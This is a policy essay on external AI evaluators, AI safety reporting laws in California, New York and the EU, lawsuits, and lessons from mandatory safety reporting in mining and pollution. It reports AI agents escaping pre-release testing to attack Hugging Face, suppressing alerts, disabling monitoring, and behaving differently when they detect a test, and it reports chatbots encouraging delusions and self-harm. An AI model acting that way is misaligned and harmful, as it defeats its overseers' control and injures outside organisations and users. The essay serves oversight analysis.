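Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the review that had the most access. The reviews it didn't redact had less access. Evaluators who see little confidential information have little that needs redacting, so a lack of redactions is only weak evidence that a review is good.

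Financial auditors never show shareholders their files. Investors accept this because the accounting rules are public, states license the auditors, inspectors read the files, and negligent auditors can be taken to court. AI evaluators who also keep their evidence private are subject to much weaker safeguards.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. She therefore wants evaluators to investigate for themselves and publish far more evidence, so that other scientists could form their own view and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead starts from the developers' claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify.

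Apollo's approach suits test dates, incident counts and monitoring coverage, which a company can report precisely today, while Cotra's suits the overall level of risk, for which a precise claim might be years away.

### Embedded evaluators

Both METR reviews of the August report began before Anthropic announced its terms for embedded evaluators. The main reason for embedding evaluators, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can also see which monitors are running and what staff do when one raises an alarm.

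Anthropic has named three evaluators, starting with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and mentioned early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a narrower job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for two of them, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for the other two.

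| Company | Evaluator | Main task | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Attack models, assess alignment, test safeguards | Comparable to an employee's |
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks | Six people, with nearly the access of the company's own risk team |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models undermine their developers' controls | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
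| OpenAI | Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings during training | Its researchers, using its own software |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Selected versions of the model, test records and monitoring records |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks on site |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.)

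Anthropic gives outside evaluators broader access than OpenAI does, at least on paper. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic also has company computers and a place to work. OpenAI gives its evaluators the access it thinks each project needs. Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's pilot falls short of that promise, although he welcomes it and thinks the partners are credible.

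**The right to publish** is stronger than it was in the spring, when Anthropic could still veto a review. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's embedded team can publish its conclusions without a company veto. But the redacted study of Anthropic's progress showed that a company can allow every conclusion to be published and still remove most of the evidence.

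Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also agreed not to publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager brushed aside a warning, and nobody wrote anything down. OpenAI could decline to attest, and Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip, but also the unwritten objections that a decision register is most likely to miss.

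Accenture looks weakest on pay and conflicts of interest. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because Accenture helps clients adopt AI and relies on Claude for its own work, it has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Andersen's consulting contracts gave it similar reasons to keep Enron happy.

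METR is in a better position. The nonprofit evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary before publication (METR, 2026). It also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still needs companies to grant it access, and it acknowledges that they have done so and have let it use their models for free.

OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which in other fields stop people from moving directly between an overseer and the organization it oversees. There are many ties to disclose. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down, and he thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. METR began inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such ties are hard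 to avoid in a small field and don't prove bias, so each published opinion should list them.

### The auditor pledge in the White House accord

OpenAI says its pilot lives up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary but "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation.

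In Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This wording lets a company choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, and an evaluator can spend months testing a model without checking any figure the company has published. Without common rules on access, pay and publication, a company could probably also meet the pledge by hiring a sympathetic firm for a week. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the terms as telling companies to police themselves.

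The pledge still gave outsiders a commitment to hold companies to, and OpenAI announced its assessors within seven weeks. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could inspect AI evaluators the way the accounting board inspects auditors, if it had enough staff and the legal power to read the evaluators' files.

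### Monitoring as the weak point

In *Berkeley Law professor*, Stavros Gadinis (2026), who teaches law at Berkeley, divides a company's self-government into writing rules, applying them to real decisions, and monitoring how well it kept them. He thinks Anthropic's approach is weakest on monitoring, which is the job auditors exist to check. He credits Anthropic with leading the industry in writing rules, since it published the first policy linking safety tests to dangerous capabilities. He also thinks it has been clear about its decisions so far, including the one to hold back Mythos.

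Monitoring is harder because the people who discover a failure often have reasons to hide it. Gadinis cites Equity Funding, Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX, where insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. He is also concerned by disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus that the company's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

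This problem is especially serious for a PBC. The balancing duty and the Long-Term Benefit Trust protect directors who want to put safety ahead of profit, but directors can only act on dangers they have been told about.

Anthropic has disclosed embarrassing failures, such as the lapse in its biological safeguards, but those disclosures don't show how many others it missed. An embedded evaluator could estimate that number by searching for incidents independently and comparing its list with the company's. Having an evaluator proves much less than that comparison would, since all four companies that Gadinis names had outside auditors.

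### Who should pay

Anthropic largely accepts the objection that companies shouldn't fund their own evaluators. Stanciuc reports that when Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, but said it is paying directly because neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

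There is enough money to pay for audits. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. If Anthropic paid its share into a common fund and other developers contributed in proportion to their revenue, an independent body could hire the evaluators at fixed rates, as was done through the central pool in Gujarat.

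Assigning auditors at random would be harder because only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they specialise in different dangers. Gujarat had enough firms doing the same job to choose one at random. Random checks would work better. Each quarter, the body could pick a fifth of a company's reported figures and have a second team recalculate them from the logs, without telling the company or the first team in advance which figures it would choose.

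If the developers appointed the fund's managers, they would be indirectly choosing their own auditors. If the money were public, an administration in a dispute with a developer could pressure evaluators whose budget it controlled. Anthropic has already had such a dispute with the federal government, over the company's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bills that would place government evaluators inside the companies carry the same risk. A levy fixed by law, like the one that pays for inspections of accountants, would leave evaluators less exposed to pressure from developers or the government.

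Pooling the fees would also leave each company in control of what evaluators can see. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information even though it wasn't paying for a favourable answer, and an evaluator who annoys a company may not be invited back. It would help if every audit opinion listed the requests the company refused and its reasons for refusing.

A PBC could adopt some of this before any fund exists. It could require outside certification in its charter and take the choice of evaluator away from management, as Sarbanes-Oxley did with the choice of auditor at listed companies. At Anthropic, the evaluator could be chosen by the trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, although the Foundation owns roughly a quarter of the business being evaluated.

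## What AI laws already make companies report, and how they are enforced

Delaware's rules for PBCs don't require Anthropic or OpenAI to disclose how they test their models, but some newer AI laws do. The most important are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. These laws apply to developers based on the models they build and, under the two state laws, their revenue, regardless of corporate form. Google, part of an ordinary corporation, has the same duties as Anthropic, and a company that dropped its PBC status, as xAI dropped its Nevada equivalent, would still have all those duties.

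| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and its code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of frontier models; most duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
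| What they publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Safety framework and risk management documents | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of safety documents |
| What they send to officials | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Disclosure filings; incident reports | Full safety framework; a report on each model; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
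| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for older ones |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as a way to build public trust without holding back innovation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check.

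The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models that its own staff use. The act doesn't set these thresholds. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

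With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company can therefore comply without mentioning smaller harms.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable" schedule they choose. These summaries and all incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due that day. The annual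 summary will contain anonymised totals, so readers can't use it to compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

The act's rules on redactions are better. A company that redacts part of a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

### New York and the European Union

New York's law was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law, and the law firm Davis Polk dates the final version to 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the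 rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in two useful ways. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law.

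The EU's law covers more models than California's because its computing threshold is a tenth as high and it has no revenue test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies with the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and regulators presume that a company following it complies with the law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

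Under the code, a company must send regulators a detailed report on each model before release, covering its risks, safeguards and outside evaluations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for public summaries of these documents only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials may therefore learn more about a model than anyone in California does, even though the European public learns less.

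The penalties also differ greatly. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that California's main duties cover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the same fine is 0.002%, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion.

### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was an early test of these laws. California officials said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

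The reason lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident". SB 53 recognises four kinds:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

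Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage from the attack, which rules out the first three. The fourth comes closer, but it requires deception aimed at the developer and a judgment about catastrophic risk, which the developer makes first. The law therefore requires developers to report a break-in at another company only if it was disastrous or involved a particular kind of deceit. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

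The EU's code defines serious incidents more broadly. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, they include cyberattacks as well as deaths, severe harm to physical or mental health and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies have two days to report the disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

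OpenAI notified the European authorities of the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under EU law but that future incidents might not be. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) describes one possible gap, a research exemption that some lawyers think covers the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, the law is weakest during pre-release testing, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped.

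State laws that require incident reports don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use. The EU's code calls for more, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any patterns among near misses. The European Commission published a matching template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation, which leaves companies to investigate themselves. It adds that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers,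 government evaluators and the companies involved, not from mandatory reports.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A law with that wording would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover an agent that crashed a hospital's computers without reading any confidential files. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that state lawmakers now want to revisit SB 53, less than a year after it took effect.

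### The Midas Project's allegation

SB 53 lets each company write its own rules and makes those rules binding. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year by ignoring its own rules.

In the framework it published in May to comply with California's AI safety law, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It is supposed to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, which determines the safeguards it must use. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers to its next three major releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

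OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices match regulatory requirements. This may satisfy the law for hacking, since OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, "critical". The reply is weaker on loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess that risk.

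Nobody seems to dispute that the tiers are missing. A court would have to decide whether their absence broke the law, and only California's attorney general can bring the case. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if the court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each of the four missing tiers separately for every release.

The allegation is still good evidence that precise promises help outsiders check whether a company complied. The Midas Project made it using only OpenAI's framework and the published reports on its models. But holding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that companies choose the rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it." If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control, outsiders would have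 had no specific commitment to check.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's PBC. The complaint's cover cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

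No court has tested the complaint's allegations. The complaint describes an attack that involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and calls it "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from experimental models and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

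Much of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public. According to the complaint, the company repeatedly said it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public, because OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

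OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

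The public record may leave out many incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. The two counts may use different definitions, but if they measure the same thing, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of its cases. The larger number became public because a prosecutor had the power to demand it and then filed a lawsuit, not because a reporting law required it.

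General laws can also carry much larger penalties than SB 53. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts have counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

### Harm to users and the federal inquiry

Other prosecutors are more concerned with chatbot users. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company also faces more than a dozen private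 suits over alleged harms. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

None of the three AI laws would have given the public the figures needed to judge these allegations. One user's suicide is far below California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The EU's code covers individual deaths that result from a model, but the reports go to officials. The suits may eventually force OpenAI to disclose how many such cases it knew about. Even then, a collection of cases wouldn't show whether these harms are more common among users than in a comparison group.

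The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena is not evidence of wrongdoing, but Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

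The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters.

This early record suggests that the duty to publish affects companies more than the duty to report incidents. SB 53 made OpenAI commit in writing to four risk categories, which gave its critics something to check. But the largest known incident fell outside the reporting rule, and American officials have pursued it with subpoenas and older laws against deception. It is not yet clear whether any of this has made companies more careful, because the laws are new, the cases are unresolved, and embarrassment over the attack also led companies to tighten their safeguards.

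### If a benefit report is false

The same laws could apply to a benefit report, for example if Anthropic claimed in its next one that it had tested every model before staff used it, when it had tested only 60% of them.

SB 53 itself might apply to a benefit report. It bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its safety framework, and it doesn't limit this to documents the act requires. The penalty is again at most $1 million, and the act excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

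Reporting a false figure could cost a company far more under securities law. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, investors can sue if a company knowingly or recklessly makes a materially false statement and they lose money because they relied on it. If the true figure came out and Anthropic's shares fell by 1%, the company would lose about $15 billion in market value at its November valuation. Only people who had bought at the inflated price could claim, and they would have to show that the revelation caused the fall. They wouldn't need to meet section 367's ownership test, because it applies to suits over the balancing duty, not to suits over false statements. Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales, so it can apply to OpenAI even though the company hasn't listed its shares.

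Many false statements about public benefit wouldn't break this rule. Exaggerating the number of African clinics that use Claude probably wouldn't matter to investors. Courts also treat vague optimism as harmless salesmanship, so a fraud case over the goal that "AI's benefits are shared by everyone" would fail.

Consumer protection law doesn't depend on investors. The FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and California's law is similar. These laws give the public some indirect protection that Delaware law doesn't provide, because a prosecutor can act for people who have no claim of their own against a PBC's board. But consumers can't be misled by a report that only stockholders receive, so a company that publishes its benefit report takes on a legal risk it could avoid by keeping the report private.

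### Does liability make companies say less?

Nike's experience suggests that the risk of being sued over false statements can discourage companies from reporting. In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit claiming that Nike had made false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had made the statements in press releases and letters, and argued that they were part of a public debate, not advertising. It settled for $1.5 million in 2003. Nike held back its corporate responsibility report during the case and didn't publish another until 2005.

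American securities law also gives companies a reason to disclose less. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company doesn't violate the main part of Rule 10b-5 by leaving something out unless the omission makes what it did say misleading. A PBC that publishes no figure for monitoring its agents therefore takes less legal risk than one that publishes a wrong figure. Executives have also now seen that a company's disclosure of its failures can be used against it. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own announcement that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

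Nike's decision to hold back its report is a strong argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but a much weaker one against mandatory metrics, because no law required Nike to publish. If a law defined the figure and set a deadline, leaving the figure out would be a violation, and a vague answer would visibly fail to comply. Nike reported again in 2005 and named more than 700 factories, so liability had not permanently stopped it from disclosing.

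Existing securities law protects companies that make honest mistakes. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, covers only misleading statements made intentionally or recklessly. A separate safe harbour protects listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, although it doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic could announce that it aims to test 100% of its models next year, test only 90% and report the shortfall without committing fraud, but it could be liable if it knowingly reported 100%.

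Some chilling effect would remain, since even a company that wins a lawsuit has to pay its lawyers. It would probably affect the explanations that accompany the figures, where a company might stop speculating about why an incident happened. That loss is a reason to have companies send candid analysis to officials or auditors and publish only the figures.

### Bills that would add evaluators

Three major proposals in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would go further than the state laws, though none had passed by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with its own evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take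 18 months to start. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

California has adopted laws that set what the governor's office calls the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws set up a system for certifying auditors, whose registry must be fully running by January 2029, but de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that they don't yet require any model to be audited. Another bill, the Assure Act, would put outside safety auditors in the major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

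### What the laws leave out

SB 53 and the EU's rules already require companies to report part of what outsiders need to know about safety testing, but much less about governance decisions and effects on people. The RAISE Act is similar enough to SB 53 that it leaves most of the same gaps.

| Proposed metric | What SB 53 or EU rules already require | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested before internal use | Confidential summaries of risk to California | The share of models tested |
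| Tests before release, and results against the framework | Public summary for each new model; fuller report to EU officials | The margin below each threshold; smaller harms |
| Days of outside testing | How far outsiders were involved | Dates, model version and safeguards for each tester |
| Unsafe actions and monitored activity | No standard figures | Both rates, for each setting |
| Safety incidents | Reports of serious cases to officials; anonymised totals in California | Each company's near misses, with the number of runs |
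| Framework changes | New text and a justification within 30 days | Who approved the change |
| Internal complaints | An anonymous channel, with quarterly reports to directors | Numbers upheld, and what happened to those who complained |
| Decision register, delayed releases and overruled objections | Nothing comparable | Almost everything |
| Effects on people | Reports of deaths and serious harm to EU officials; a public summary of training data | Rates, comparison groups and payments to authors |

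Most of the missing safety figures belong in laws that cover every developer. Unmonitored agents are as dangerous at Google as at Anthropic, and a company could escape a duty tied to PBC status by giving up that status. California could amend SB 53 to require developers to report the share of agent runs they monitor, whether or not they are PBCs.

The decision register and the reporting on effects on people are different because they show whether directors weighed the public benefit against profit, which only a PBC's directors have a legal duty to do. Anthropic could comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code without recording who decided to hold back Mythos, who objected or how much revenue the delay cost.

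## What mandatory reporting changed in other high-risk industries

Other high-risk industries have had to report on safety for decades, so researchers have had time to measure some of the effects. One reporting rule seems to have prevented serious injuries in mines, but another led surgeons to turn away their sickest patients.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform bill it was then writing. The section requires mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list severe safety citations, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds miners in imminent danger, an American company must tell investors within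 four business days. The rule has no materiality test, so even a large company must report citations too small to matter to its investors.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration, whose inspectors write the citations, had already been posting them on its website since 2000, usually within a day. But few people visited the site, and it often listed a mine under a subsidiary that outsiders couldn't easily connect to its parent company. The new rule put the same records where investors and journalists would see them, under the parent's name.

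This is the closest parallel to a safety report from Anthropic. As a listed company, Anthropic now files financial reports, but its safety disclosures are scattered across system cards, risk reports and web pages.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) uses data from 2002 to 2013 to compare mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. After the disclosure rule took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the SEC filers' mines, relative to the others. The injury count includes only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week, which are hard to hide. The filers' mines averaged about 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people, so a 13% reduction means about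 one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 miners.

Christensen and colleagues tested several other explanations. Public anger after the disaster might have affected large listed companies more than private ones, but the two groups had responded similarly to an earlier disaster and the 2006 law that followed it. Inspectors might have started recording severe violations as minor ones to spare companies the publicity, but minor citations fell too. Listed companies also did not sell their worst mines to private owners more often than before.

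The improvement wasn't free. Output per hour at the affected coal mines fell by 7.1%, which cost their owners about 0.9% of revenue.

Investors' reactions probably explain part of the change. Share prices fell an average of 2% after a company first announced an imminent-danger order, and about half a percent after later announcements. Before the rule, when such orders appeared only on the agency's website, prices hardly moved. These price results are only weakly significant, but Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds' holdings in a company also fell more than twice as much when the company announced the order itself.

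Anthropic could copy this by putting a table of safety figures in its annual report to investors, including the share of agent runs it monitored and the number of outside systems its models broke into. However, the mining companies were repeating citations that government inspectors had written, while Anthropic would be reporting its own figures. The study is good evidence for making verified figures more prominent, but it doesn't show that doing the same with unchecked figures would help.

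### How much of the fall in toxic releases was real

Since 1987, the Toxics Release Inventory has required American factories above certain thresholds to report how much of each listed chemical they release. The companies produce the figures themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes them.

EPA figures cited by the Mackinac Center, a think tank, show that reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell 42% from their 1988 level, or by nearly 1.5 billion pounds. *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, says releases of a longer list of chemicals fell 30% between 2001 and 2010, but warns that the figures are companies' own estimates and sometimes dramatically understate the pollution.

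Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors didn't always show similar drops. A plant can lower its reported emissions by changing the formula it uses to estimate them, without releasing any less of the chemical.

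The reported figures also had some basis in fact. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) found that reported releases were associated with shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights, and that several of the chemicals increased the risk of infant death. Invented figures would be unlikely to predict babies' health, so some of the reported fall was probably real, but these studies don't show how much.

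It is even harder to say how much of the real fall was due to disclosure. Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with, and regulators tightened other pollution rules in the same years. The mine study had both an earlier trend and a group of mines the rule didn't cover for comparison.

Changes in the rules also made the totals harder to compare. The EPA doubled the list of chemicals in 1995, which would have raised the total even if no factory had polluted more. In December 2006, according to the congressional watchdog GAO, it let more facilities file a simpler form instead of the detailed one. This gave the public less information but did not reduce pollution.

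AI developers will have the same problem whenever they improve a monitor. Suppose a company's old monitor finds 100 unsafe actions in one quarter, and a better one finds 150 in the next. The company should run both monitors on the same activity for at least one quarter. If the old monitor finds only 80 in the second quarter, the company's agents have probably improved, even though the published count has risen by half.

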